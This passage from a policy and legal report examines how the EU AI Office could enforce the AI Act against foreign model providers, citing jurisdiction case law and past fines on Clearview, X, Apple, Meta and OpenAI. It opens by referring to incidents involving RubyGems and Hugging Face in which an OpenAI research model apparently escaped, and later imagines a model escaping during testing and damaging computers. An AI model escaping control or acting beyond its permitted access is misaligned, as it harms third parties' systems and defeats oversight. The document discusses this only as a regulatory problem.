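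OpenAI seems to have the stronger position on this point, since a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. That could change if the model shares a training run with one that OpenAI sells. The Commission might also argue that Article 55 covers a model's earlier testing once the model is released. A court would probably reject that argument, because Article 2(8) would then protect only models that never reach the market.

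OpenAI also has a defence based on timing. The incidents involving RubyGems and Hugging Face took place in May and July, when providers already had duties but the Commission could not yet fine them for a breach. EU law generally bars retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show a failure that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that was never corrected. The answers to its October question about what the companies have changed could help show whether there was such a failure.

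Even a successful case might not prevent another escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can respond to a restriction by saying that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. Pandit wants regulators to specify the safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its provider has dealt with the safety problem. He also suggested checking whether companies have kept their promises under the Code of Practice.

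### Who signed the Code of Practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, also included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. None of the large Chinese laboratories appeared on the first list.

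A different code, on labelling AI-generated content, has many more signatories. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions more than 180 organisations.

When a provider signs the Code of Practice, the AI Office has more precise standards to apply. Soares lists promises by OpenAI and Anthropic to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which is open to interpretation. The Code gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. If OpenAI, for example, learned of such a breach in May and had filed nothing by September, the Office could cite the five-day deadline rather than argue over what counts as undue delay.

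OpenAI could still argue that the incident was not serious enough, or that the research exemption covered it. Breaking the Code is not a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to prove a breach of Article 55, and could use OpenAI's failure to follow the Code as evidence.

Signing does not protect a company from requests either, since the two companies that received the October questions are both signatories.

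### Requests to Chinese providers

Asked about Chinese AI startups, Virkkunen confirmed to Reuters on 9 October that at least some Chinese providers had received requests, and added that the most capable models came from the United States and China. The Commission has not named the companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are obvious candidates for the copyright questions because Maynard found no training summary from any of them, but this is an inference.

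The Commission has also not explained how it delivered the requests. Delivery could be disputed if a laboratory has no representative in the EU.

Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing the responses, but it is unclear from its report whether any Chinese company had replied. She also did not identify the developers with which the Commission had been in close dialogue before August. It is therefore uncertain whether the AI Office has had any real exchange with a Chinese laboratory. If a laboratory did not reply, that would be the first serious test of whether these powers work on a company with no presence in Europe.

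### Staff, money and outside help

Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the AI Office had 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The figures came from an answer by Virkkunen. Even if those 40 people only handled the requests, there would be little more than one person for each provider contacted. They must also follow new models, prepare evaluations and, if Bloomberg is right, soon run cases against two of the world's leading AI companies.

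Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs. He said the Commission must now give the Office political backing, money and technical expertise so that it can act immediately.

It is hard to tell how much money the Office has for enforcement, because it is part of the Commission's digital department and shares that department's budget. One indication is a 2025 tender for outside technical help with AI safety, worth about €9 million over three years. The tender covered risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That is about €3 million a year across all these risks, which is modest for a regulator that may have to test several companies' largest models.

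The scientific panel adds expertise but not full-time staff. According to the European Commission, its 60 members serve in a personal capacity for 24 months, and most work at universities. They helped with the October requests within weeks at most. But when the panel first met in person, on 23 November, its members were still defining their initial projects on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

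The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, Mätzler reports. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the digital department, and Pisonero Hernández notes that Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. The offer is encouraging, but Anthropic made it voluntarily. The AI Office has also been working on qualification and independence requirements for the outside evaluators that providers hire under the Code, according to a European Commission call for workshop participants. Until the Office settles these requirements, officials will find it harder to judge how far to rely on those evaluators' tests.

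A team of this size can send letters and read the replies, but testing a model and defending the results in court would take far more work. Uuk, who had called for stronger powers in comments on the draft rules, described the August requests as a necessary first step that would not be enough to enforce the Act. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, the staff running them may have little time to pursue a Chinese laboratory that has not answered.

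## What EU courts have decided about companies abroad

An AI lab in Hangzhou that ignored the AI Office's letters could argue that the Commission has no authority over it. EU courts have heard this argument from foreign companies for more than fifty years, mostly in competition cases, and have usually rejected it. No EU court appears to have ruled on it under the AI Act.

The competition cases are useful because the EU treaties ban cartels and abuses of market power without specifying where the companies must be or act. The judges had to work out the geographical limits themselves, within what international law allows.

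### Wood Pulp: conduct implemented in the EU

In 1984 the Commission found that about 40 wood pulp producers had coordinated the prices they charged European paper mills. The producers were in the United States, Canada, Finland and other countries outside what was then the European Community. Several argued that the Community could not regulate agreements that foreign companies had made abroad.

The Court of Justice disagreed in *Ahlström Osakeyhtiö v Commission* (1988), usually called Wood Pulp. It distinguished between making a cartel agreement and implementing it, and held that the place of implementation is decisive, because companies could otherwise escape the law by meeting elsewhere. The producers had implemented their agreement in the Community by selling pulp there at coordinated prices, and it did not matter whether they used subsidiaries, agents or branches.

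The producers lost on jurisdiction, but in 1993 the Court annulled most of the Commission's findings because the similar prices had a plausible explanation other than collusion. A foreign AI provider could likewise lose on jurisdiction and still win on the evidence.

### Gencor and Intel: effects felt in the EU

In *Gencor v Commission* (1999), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, held that international law allows the EU to apply its merger rules if a merger will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. Gencor, a South African company, and Lonrho, a British one, wanted to combine their platinum mining businesses in South Africa. South Africa's competition authority did not object, but the Commission blocked the merger because it would have left two groups dominating world supply. The court upheld the Commission's decision.

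The Court of Justice confirmed this "qualified effects" test for other competition cases in *Intel v Commission* (2017). The Commission had fined the American chip maker €1.06 billion for trying to shut out its rival AMD. Part of the case concerned Intel's payments to Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, to delay or cancel laptops with AMD chips. Intel argued that EU law did not cover a deal between an American and a Chinese company over chips delivered in China. The Court held that probable effects in the EU were enough and that Intel's strategy should be judged as a whole, not deal by deal. It sent the case back to the General Court on other grounds.

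The Court explained the test further in February 2026, when it ruled on appeals by airlines that had coordinated surcharges on air freight. The airlines disputed the Commission's power over cargo flown into Europe from other continents. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026), the Commission needs to satisfy only one of the two tests, implementation or qualified effects. An effect is foreseeable if the companies should have expected it from practical experience, but not if it results from an extraordinary chain of events. It can be immediate even if other businesses, such as the freight forwarders in this case, come between the companies and European customers, provided those businesses act in a way that is normal for the market.

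### How far these rulings apply to AI models

The competition rulings strongly support the Commission when a foreign company offers its model directly to Europeans, because selling access to a model in Germany closely resembles selling pulp there. The AI Act also already contains the territorial rule that judges had to develop for competition law, since a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market.

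The company might object that Article 55 regulates what it does at home, such as how it tests the model or protects a data centre in Texas. The Court of Justice answered a similar objection in *Air Transport Association of America* (2011). US airlines had challenged an EU law that required them to hold permits for the emissions from entire flights to and from Europe, including the parts over the Atlantic and the United States. The Court held that the EU could make the use of its airports conditional on meeting EU standards, even though some of the pollution occurred elsewhere. But the United States, China and other countries protested, and the EU largely limited the scheme to flights within Europe.

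The effects test is less useful under the AI Act than in competition law. It determines whether international law permits the EU to regulate conduct abroad, but it cannot extend the Act to conduct the text does not cover. If a non-EU company's unreleased model escaped during testing and damaged computers in Paris, the harm might satisfy the effects test, but the Commission would still have to show that the company had placed the model on the EU market.

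The test could help where a model reaches Europe through another company's product. If a Californian developer supplies its model to an app maker in Seoul without excluding EU use, the developer should expect the app to reach Germany. The air freight rulings suggest that the app maker's involvement would not make the effect too indirect to meet the test.

### Nuctech: data held in China

The rulings so far concern which conduct the EU may regulate. In the Nuctech case, the question is whether the Commission may also demand evidence stored abroad. The case arose under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a 2022 law that lets the Commission investigate whether money from non-EU governments gives companies an unfair advantage in the EU.

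Nuctech is a Chinese manufacturer of security scanners with subsidiaries in Warsaw and Rotterdam. Commission officials inspected both subsidiaries from 23 to 26 April 2024 and asked for the mailboxes of several employees who were Chinese citizens. The subsidiaries replied that the emails were on their parent company's servers in China. The Commission ordered them to preserve the mailboxes and hand over the contents by 27 May, when the inspection would resume. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*, obstructing such an inspection can lead to a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

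On 29 May the subsidiaries asked the General Court to annul the inspection decision and the demands that followed, and to suspend them in the meantime. They argued that:

- the Commission could not extend its investigation to territory outside the EU;
- the regulation covers only documents "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", and their parent controlled these;
- handing over the data could breach Chinese laws on data security, personal information and state secrets, with up to seven years in prison for those responsible.

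In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the President of the EU General Court refused the suspension on 12 August 2024. The President accepted that the Commission must be able to request information from companies outside the EU, because otherwise companies in Europe could defeat investigations by storing their data abroad.

The subsidiaries also lacked evidence. They had not explained why their staff could not open the mailboxes from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. The laws they cited allowed disclosure with prior approval, but they had not shown that they or their parent had applied for it, or that the emails contained any state secrets. They also had not suggested another way to supply the information lawfully.

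The President added that the group had chosen to do business in the EU and could not, in principle, use another country's law to avoid EU rules. The employees also used these mailboxes for their daily work in Europe.

The Vice-President of the Court of Justice rejected the subsidiaries' appeal in March 2025 only because they had not shown that they would suffer serious and irreparable harm while waiting for a judgment. The ruling therefore did not decide whether the Commission may demand data held in China.

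According to Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024), the President's order has implications for other EU laws, including the Digital Services Act. That is plausible, but the title overstates the result. The President decided only whether to suspend the demands and stated that the order did not prejudge the main case.

The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. By then the dispute was about 21 archived mailboxes. *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (VBB, 2026), a note by the firm representing the subsidiaries, identifies two new legal questions: whether the subsidiaries could access the mailboxes, and whether the demands complied with international law. *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Nuctech defended companies' freedom to organise their own computer systems. The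 Commission's lawyers replied that companies active in Europe must follow EU rules and must not hinder investigations.

The court had not ruled by mid-June, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), and no judgment appears to have followed since.

Simmons & Simmons expect the final judgment to influence investigations under other EU laws, possibly including AI law. Under the AI Act, the judgment would matter most for inspections of companies that run chatbots on their own models. If officials inspected the Munich office of a Hangzhou laboratory, they could face the same question about files that the office's staff can open but the laboratory stores in China. A ruling for Nuctech would weaken requests under Article 91 less, because they go to the provider itself, which normally controls the files. The 2024 order supports such requests, but if the provider does not reply, officials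 still have to penalise it from Brussels.

### When foreign law forbids compliance

EU courts rarely excuse a company because of foreign law. In cartel cases, the company must prove that foreign law required its conduct. If the law only encouraged the conduct, the company remains liable, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in the air freight cases. The Court had applied the same distinction in *Wood Pulp*, where American law exempted export cartels from US competition rules but did not require anyone to form one. In *Gencor*, South Africa had likewise permitted the merger without requiring it.

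This defence may not apply to the AI Act. It exists in competition law because the cartel rules punish companies for their own choices, and obeying a legal command is not a choice. The AI Act requires providers to hand over documents and give access to models. A provider legally forbidden to do so would probably have to argue that the fine was disproportionate or that it was not at fault, since Article 101 of the Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent conduct.

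In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the Court of Justice was more sympathetic to a company facing conflicting laws. EU law barred a German telephone company from complying with certain American sanctions, but its parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. The Court held that the German judges had to consider whether enforcing the EU prohibition would cause the company disproportionate economic loss. They also had to consider that the company had apparently not asked the Commission for an exemption.

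Both *Bank Melli* and the Nuctech order suggest that a provider should ask for permission before it refuses to comply. Suppose the Commission orders a Chinese laboratory to give access to its model's source code, and Chinese law forbids the laboratory to export it. The laboratory would have a much better case if it had applied for approval to export the code, received a written refusal, and offered to let officials test the model on its own servers. If it only cited Chinese law, it would probably lose.

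A formal order from the company's own government would be stronger evidence, but the Nuctech subsidiaries had no such order when they lost in 2024. On 15 May 2026, China's Ministry of Justice prohibited organisations and individuals from helping to carry out the Commission's cross-border measures against Nuctech. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* describes the rules the ministry used. In August the ministry took similar action over an investigation of the retailer JD.com, according to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026).

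Even then, the Commission could argue strongly that the provider can comply with both laws by leaving the EU market, although the provider might still have to provide documents about models it had already sold there. A court is therefore more likely to reduce the fine than to cancel it.

### Notifying a company with no EU address

The simplest way for the Commission to deliver a decision is to send it to the office of the provider's representative. If the provider has no representative, the Commission can send the decision abroad, for example by registered post or courier, or ask the provider to authorise a lawyer in the EU to accept it.

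Continental Can, a packaging company in New York, argued that the Commission had not properly notified it of a decision. In *Continental Can v Commission* (1973), the Court of Justice held that notification is valid if the decision reaches the company and the company is able to read it. A company that receives a decision cannot invalidate the notification by refusing to read it.

Mistakes in delivering a Commission decision do not make the decision unlawful. In the Dyestuffs case (1972), the British chemical company ICI complained that the Commission had allowed its decision to be delivered to a subsidiary's office. The United Kingdom was then outside the Community. The Court dismissed the complaint because ICI knew the full text and had sued in time. It added that in some circumstances irregular delivery could prevent the time limit for suing from starting.

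That time limit is two months. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), the period runs from publication or notification, or from the date the company learned of the decision if neither has happened. Publication on an EU body's website counts if legislation provides for it. The AI Act does not require the Commission to publish decisions on models, so a notice on its website would probably not start the period for a Chinese laboratory.

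In *Gbagbo v Council* (2013), the Court accepted that the time limit for challenging EU sanctions could run from a notice in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette, when direct communication was impossible because the person's address was unknown. But the sanctions rules expressly provided for such notices, and the AI Act has no comparable provision for model providers.

Delivering a decision abroad can also cause a diplomatic dispute, because some governments object when foreign authorities send official documents directly to people on their territory. The Commission should use more than one delivery method and keep proof of every attempt. Otherwise, a laboratory that opened a European office in 2035 could argue that an old fine never took effect because the decision never arrived.

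### When a subsidiary answers for its parent

Under EU competition law, companies in the same group can be liable for one another because the law applies to the whole undertaking, or economic unit. A subsidiary does not become liable just because a decision is delivered to it. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the Court of Justice confirmed that a parent is presumed to control the market conduct of a subsidiary it wholly owns. The Commission can therefore fine the parent for the subsidiary's cartel unless the parent disproves that control.

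*Sumal v Mercedes Benz Trucks España* (2021) extended liability in the opposite direction, from parent to subsidiary. The Commission had fined Daimler, a German manufacturer, for taking part in a truck cartel. Sumal, a Spanish company that had bought two trucks, claimed about €22,000 in damages from Daimler's Spanish subsidiary, although the Commission's decision did not name the subsidiary. The Court held that a subsidiary can be liable if it belongs to the same economic unit as the parent and its business is linked to the subject of the infringement. A subsidiary that sells the trucks covered by the cartel meets the second condition, but one that makes an unrelated product does not.

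An American AI company's Irish subsidiary might easily meet both conditions, because its parent owns it and it sells access to the model involved in the breach. If the same rules applied, the Commission could try to hold the subsidiary liable for the parent's fine. The Commission would still have to hear the subsidiary first and name it in the decision, because EU courts do not allow it to fine a company that has had no chance to defend itself.

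The AI Act's wording probably does not allow this for model providers, because Article 101 permits fines on "providers" and does not mention undertakings. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation does apply to undertakings, and a European Commission document in the Nuctech case accordingly lists companies registered in China as part of the "undertaking under investigation".

A data protection ruling supports the same conclusion. The GDPR's rules on fines refer to undertakings, but the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that the term matters for calculating the fine, not for deciding who is liable. If the term does not extend liability to the rest of a group under the GDPR, Article 101 of the AI Act, which does not use it, is even less likely to do so. The Commission could argue that fines must be effective, but to accept that argument a court would have to penalise a company the Act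 does not mention.

The Commission has better options when a group has business in Europe. If the Irish subsidiary is the provider, the Commission can fine it directly. If the parent is the provider, national courts may still be able to seize assets the parent owns in the EU, such as its shares in the subsidiary and any licence fees the subsidiary owes it. The subsidiary would then pay those fees to the Commission instead of its parent, but it would not be liable for the fine.

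### No power to act on foreign soil

None of these rulings lets Commission officials search an office, seize a server or collect a debt in another country without permission. In the Dyestuffs case, Advocate General Mayras, who advised the Court, warned that coercion and even investigation on another state's territory would infringe its sovereignty. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation allows inspections outside the EU, but only with the other country's cooperation, according to Wolters Kluwer. The AI Act's powers over models do not include inspections.

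In practice, the Commission has relied on foreign companies' sales and premises in Europe. It could stop a merger of South African mines because the companies sold platinum to European customers. It inspected Nuctech in Warsaw and Rotterdam, not in Beijing. Wolters Kluwer reports that after Nuctech lost its request for a suspension and the Commission opened an in-depth investigation in December 2025, the company became more conciliatory in tone and said it was willing to cooperate. Nuctech had European subsidiaries and contracts to protect. A laboratory in Hangzhou that only publishes its model for download may have neither, and an EU court ruling would not give the Commission access to its offices.

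## How EU fines on foreign technology companies have fared

If a provider refuses to pay a fine under the AI Act, the Commission has to collect it through the courts of a member state where the provider has assets. Earlier EU fines on foreign technology companies give some idea of how well this could work, although regulators imposed them under other laws. The companies ranged from Apple to a website whose location seems to be unknown.

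### Collecting a Commission fine

Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (reproduced under *Institutional and Financial Provisions* in the UK's online statute book) lets the European Commission enforce a fine without suing first. The Commission takes its decision to an authority designated by a member state's government, which checks only that the document is authentic and attaches an enforcement order. The Commission can then have assets seized under that state's ordinary civil procedure, like any creditor who has won a court case.

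A provider cannot ask a national court, such as one in Dublin, to reconsider whether it broke the AI Act. National courts can hear complaints that enforcement is irregular, but only the EU courts can suspend enforcement. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Case C‑217/16* (2017) that national law determines which court hears disputes about enforcement. However, national rules must not make collection practically impossible or treat EU debts worse than similar domestic ones.

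A company that appeals against a fine can normally either pay provisionally or give the Commission a financial guarantee, usually from a bank. If the company wins, the Commission returns any payment with interest.

Article 299 does not bind courts outside the EU, so the Commission would need an order from a competent court to collect a debt in California or Hangzhou. The Commission's recovery rules, published by EU Monitor, also mention collecting debts through such an order.

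### What an AI provider might own in the EU

Bank balances are the easiest assets both to seize and to move. A provider has at least 21 days' warning of a fine, and the AI Act gives the Commission no power to freeze accounts in the meantime.

Money that EU customers owe a provider is harder to hide. If a German carmaker pays an American provider directly for access to a model, a German court can order the carmaker to pay the Commission instead. This doesn't work if the carmaker's contract is with the provider's Irish subsidiary, because the carmaker then owes the money to the subsidiary. If a provider sells subscriptions through a phone app, the debtor might be the European company that runs the app store.

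A parent company's shares in an EU subsidiary may be worth very little if the subsidiary is only a sales office with rented desks. The licence fees that a subsidiary regularly pays its parent could be worth far more.

Suppose the Commission fines a Californian provider €60 million. The provider has €3 million in a Frankfurt bank account, German customers owe it €7 million, and its Irish subsidiary pays it €50 million a year in licence fees. Seizing the account and the customers' debts would raise €10 million. The licence fees could cover the rest within a year, if Irish law let the Commission claim payments that were not yet due and the group did not rewrite the licence contract first.

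A laboratory without an office or paying customers in Europe may still own a trademark there. An EU trademark is a single registration valid in all member states, and creditors can have it seized. If the owner has no seat or establishment in the EU, Spanish courts handle the seizure, because the EU's trademark office is in Alicante. A chatbot's name would probably sell for little without the chatbot, but the buyer might be able to stop the laboratory from using the name in Europe, which could worry the laboratory more than losing the sale price.

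The Commission can also deduct a fine from money the EU owes the company, for example under a contract to supply software to EU institutions.

### Clearview AI: no EU presence and no sign of payment

Clearview AI, a company in New York, has collected more than 60 billion photos from the internet, according to the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. Its customers, mainly police forces and other government bodies, upload a picture of a face to find other pictures of the same person. Five European regulators have fined it for breaching data protection law:

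- Italy: €20 million in February 2022;
- United Kingdom: £7.5 million in May 2022;
- Greece: €20 million in July 2022;
- France: €20 million in October 2022, plus a penalty of €5.2 million in April 2023;
- Netherlands: €30.5 million in May 2024, plus up to €5.1 million in penalties.

Austria's regulator also found Clearview's conduct illegal but did not fine it.

The French regulator imposed the €5.2 million penalty on Clearview for ignoring an order, not for failing to pay the original fine. According to *Facial recognition*, a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, the regulator had given Clearview two months to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it already had. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied. The order set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, so the total covers 52 days. Because Clearview had no assets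 in France to seize, the penalty only added to a debt that France had not collected.

Clearview appears to have paid nothing towards its four EU fines and the French penalty, which total €95.7 million. CyberInsider reports that, outside the UK, Clearview neither paid the fines nor stopped processing Europeans' data. *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (Werner 2024, updated August 2025) reports that the Dutch fine was still unpaid in mid-2025 and that the extra penalty was accruing. These are secondary reports, but they are consistent with noyb's account that regulators had found no way to enforce their decisions.

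Clearview never challenged the EU decisions, and the Dutch regulator said the company could no longer appeal because it had not filed an objection. Fortune (2024) reported the company's position that it was not subject to EU privacy law and had no clients or premises in France, which, if true, suggests it had little in Europe to protect.

#### Attempts to reach managers and customers

Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* reports that the Dutch regulator, besides fining the company, was considering penalties against Clearview's directors personally. The regulator also warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview was illegal and could lead to large fines. Such a warning works without the company's cooperation, but achieves little if the company has no customers in the country.

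On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. EU data protection law allows member states to add criminal penalties for breaches, and Section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act makes some breaches criminal. The managers could face prison if convicted, and noyb expects the risk to be greatest if they travel to Europe. A criminal case also lets prosecutors use EU-wide procedures. No charges appear to have followed so far.

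The Commission could not copy this approach under Article 101 of the AI Act, which allows fines only on providers. If a company in San Francisco ignored the AI Office, its managers could travel to Paris without risking having to pay the company's fine themselves.

#### The dispute over jurisdiction in the UK

Clearview did fight the British fine, and the dispute over jurisdiction has lasted more than four years. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal held that the UK's Information Commissioner had no power to fine the company, because Clearview served foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal largely disagreed with that ruling on appeal in October 2025.

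In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that data protection law can apply to a foreign company whose use of data is related to monitoring, even if someone else does the monitoring. Clearview therefore could not escape the law by arguing that only its customers monitored people in Britain. The tribunal also rejected the argument that serving foreign governments took a private company outside the law. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules.

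The lower tribunal has not yet done so, because Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. The Court of Appeal set aside 19 to 21 October 2026 for the hearing (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). It does not appear to have ruled yet. A win would confirm the regulator's authority over companies abroad, but the regulator would still have to defend the fine and then find a way to collect it.

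US courts have had more effect on Clearview. In 2022 the company settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union in Illinois and agreed not to sell its database to most private businesses in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave the people affected a 23% stake in the company, then worth an estimated $225 million in total. The unpaid EU fines are almost half that total, so Clearview may have resisted them partly because paying could have ruined it.

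### Locatefamily.com: a fine for having no representative

Locatefamily.com publishes people's names, addresses and sometimes telephone numbers, often without their knowledge. People in the EU struggled to have their details removed because the website had no representative there. On 10 December 2020, the Dutch regulator fined the website €525,000 for not having one, and it announced the fine in May 2021.

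The regulator also ordered the website to appoint a representative by 18 March 2021 or pay €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000. The penalty would reach that limit after 12 weeks, so the order carried no further penalty after about 10 June. The small-business association ISME noted in *Dutch DPA imposes fine of €525,000 on Locatefamily.com* (2021) that there was no evidence of an appointment by 13 May. There is also no public sign of payment.

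The regulator may not have known where to collect the money. ISME describes Locatefamily.com as an American company, but the law firm Doyle Clayton wrote in *Failure to appoint an EU representative results in €525,000 fine* that it was unclear where the website was based. Leading AI developers are easier to find, but an anonymous group that publishes a modified open model could also be hard to locate.

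WhatsApp had reacted very differently to a similar demand. In 2014 the Dutch regulator took action against it for having no local representative, under the data protection law then in force. WSGR Data Advisor (2021) reports that WhatsApp created an establishment in Ireland before the fine became final. This was more than the regulator had asked for. However, the Dutch case may have had little to do with that choice, because WhatsApp had millions of European users and Facebook, which already had its European headquarters in Dublin, bought it in 2014.

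### X: security for the fine, and changes still to come

On 5 December 2025, after a case lasting almost two years, the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against the social network X. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission found three breaches, concerning the blue checkmark that supposedly identifies verified accounts, the public archive of advertisements, and researchers' access to data.

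X appealed to the General Court in February 2026 and met the Commission's payment deadline in March. Some headlines reported that X had paid the fine, but it may have provided a guarantee instead. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) explains that X could do either, and Sumsub's *EU Confirms Elon Musk’s X Cooperated in €120m Fine* (2026) does not specify which it chose. Either way, the Commission can expect to get the money without searching for assets if X loses the appeal.

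Despite the appeal, X proposed changes to the checkmark for EU users in March and later offered to improve the advertising archive and give eligible researchers free access to public data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that officials accepted the plan on 16 July, although a board of national regulators had found it insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. X has six months to carry out the plan, so the Commission cannot judge the results before January 2027.

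The politics have become more difficult since the fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's appeal (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission replied that it would defend its decision in court.

### Apple and Meta: changes under the threat of daily penalties

On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. It had opened both investigations 13 months earlier. Apple had restricted app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had required Facebook and Instagram users to accept personalised advertising or pay for a subscription.

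Both companies appealed to the General Court. It is unclear whether they paid their fines provisionally or gave guarantees, but neither openly refused to do one or the other.

In June 2025, Apple gave developers more freedom to promote outside offers and introduced a complicated new set of fees. Meta had already changed the advertising choices it gave users in November 2024, during the investigation. In December 2025, the Commission announced that from January 2026 Meta would offer EU users a further option with less personalised advertising.

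The fines were probably not the main reason for these changes. Each was about 0.15% of the company's annual revenue, an amount either could absorb. But under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission could also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover if the companies did not comply in time. Apple protested but changed its rules by the deadline. The AI Act probably gives the Commission no such power over model providers, so the same two companies might respond more slowly to a fine under Article 101.

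### OpenAI: a fine annulled over jurisdiction

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as the only final GDPR enforcement decision of its kind against a generative AI service. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without a proper legal basis and had failed to report a data breach that occurred on 20 March 2023. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in Italian media.

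The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the judges considered only which authority should have handled the case. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI set up an Irish company four days after the data breach, and Ireland's regulator recognised it as OpenAI's establishment in February 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland, even though the alleged violations happened earlier.

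Having an EU establishment therefore helped OpenAI avoid this fine, at least for now. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the Irish regulator can still examine the allegations. ADVANT Nctm notes that authorities in other countries had already sent their files to Ireland.

An AI provider could not use the same defence against the Commission, because no other authority supervises model providers. Opening an Irish office during an investigation would only give the Commission more assets to collect a fine from.

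The Garante's earlier emergency order had far more effect. At the end of March 2023 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. OpenAI had only just set up its Irish company, but it risked losing its Italian users.

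### Slow payment by companies with Irish headquarters

Companies with large European offices can also leave fines unpaid for years. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million. Many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a lack of assets there cannot explain most of the shortfall.

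Companies fined by the Irish regulator can wait years to pay, mainly because of Irish procedure. A court must confirm the regulator's fines before they become payable, and companies can appeal first. A Commission fine needs no such confirmation, and an appeal to the EU courts does not by itself suspend it, so X had to pay or give security within months.

Unlike Clearview, these companies are contesting their fines in court and will probably obey the rulings. If they lose, the regulator knows where they hold money that it could collect.

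### Comparing the cases

| Company | EU presence | Fine | Time taken | Payment or appeal | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | None known | €90.5 million in four EU countries, plus penalties; £7.5 million in the UK | First complaints in 2021, fines from 2022 to 2024 | EU fines apparently unpaid and not appealed; UK fine still in court | None reported in Europe |
| Locatefamily.com | None | €525,000, plus up to €120,000 | Not clear | No sign of payment | No representative found by May 2021 |
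| X | Irish company | €120 million | Almost 2 years | Paid or secured; appeal pending | Changes proposed; action plan due by January 2027 |
| Apple | Irish companies | €500 million | 13 months | Appealed; form of payment not clear | New App Store terms in June 2025 |
| Meta | Irish company | €200 million | 13 months | Appealed; form of payment not clear | New advertising choices in 2024 and 2026 |
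| OpenAI | Irish company, set up in March 2023 | €15 million | About 20 months from the data breach | Court annulled the fine in March 2026 | Changes followed the 2023 ban, before the fine |

The companies with EU operations all engaged with the process, while those without any mostly ignored it. This suggests that assets and revenue in the EU matter, but a non-random sample of six companies is not enough to estimate how much.

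The size of each fine relative to the company is one complication. Apple's fine was a tiny share of its revenue, whereas Clearview's could have threatened its survival. A small AI company with an office in Munich might also resist a fine equal to half its value, and a rich one with no European office might pay €15 million just to end a dispute.

The companies also had different incentives to comply. X can change its checkmark and keep operating, but Clearview's whole business depends on collecting photos, which regulators want it to stop. An AI provider that has only failed to publish a training summary could fix that easily, but it would have a much stronger reason to fight if the Commission asked it to withdraw its main model.

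The Commission fined X, Apple and Meta, while national authorities fined the others, so the Commission's stronger powers may also explain some of the difference in results. But Article 299 would not have helped against Clearview if the company really had nothing in the EU.

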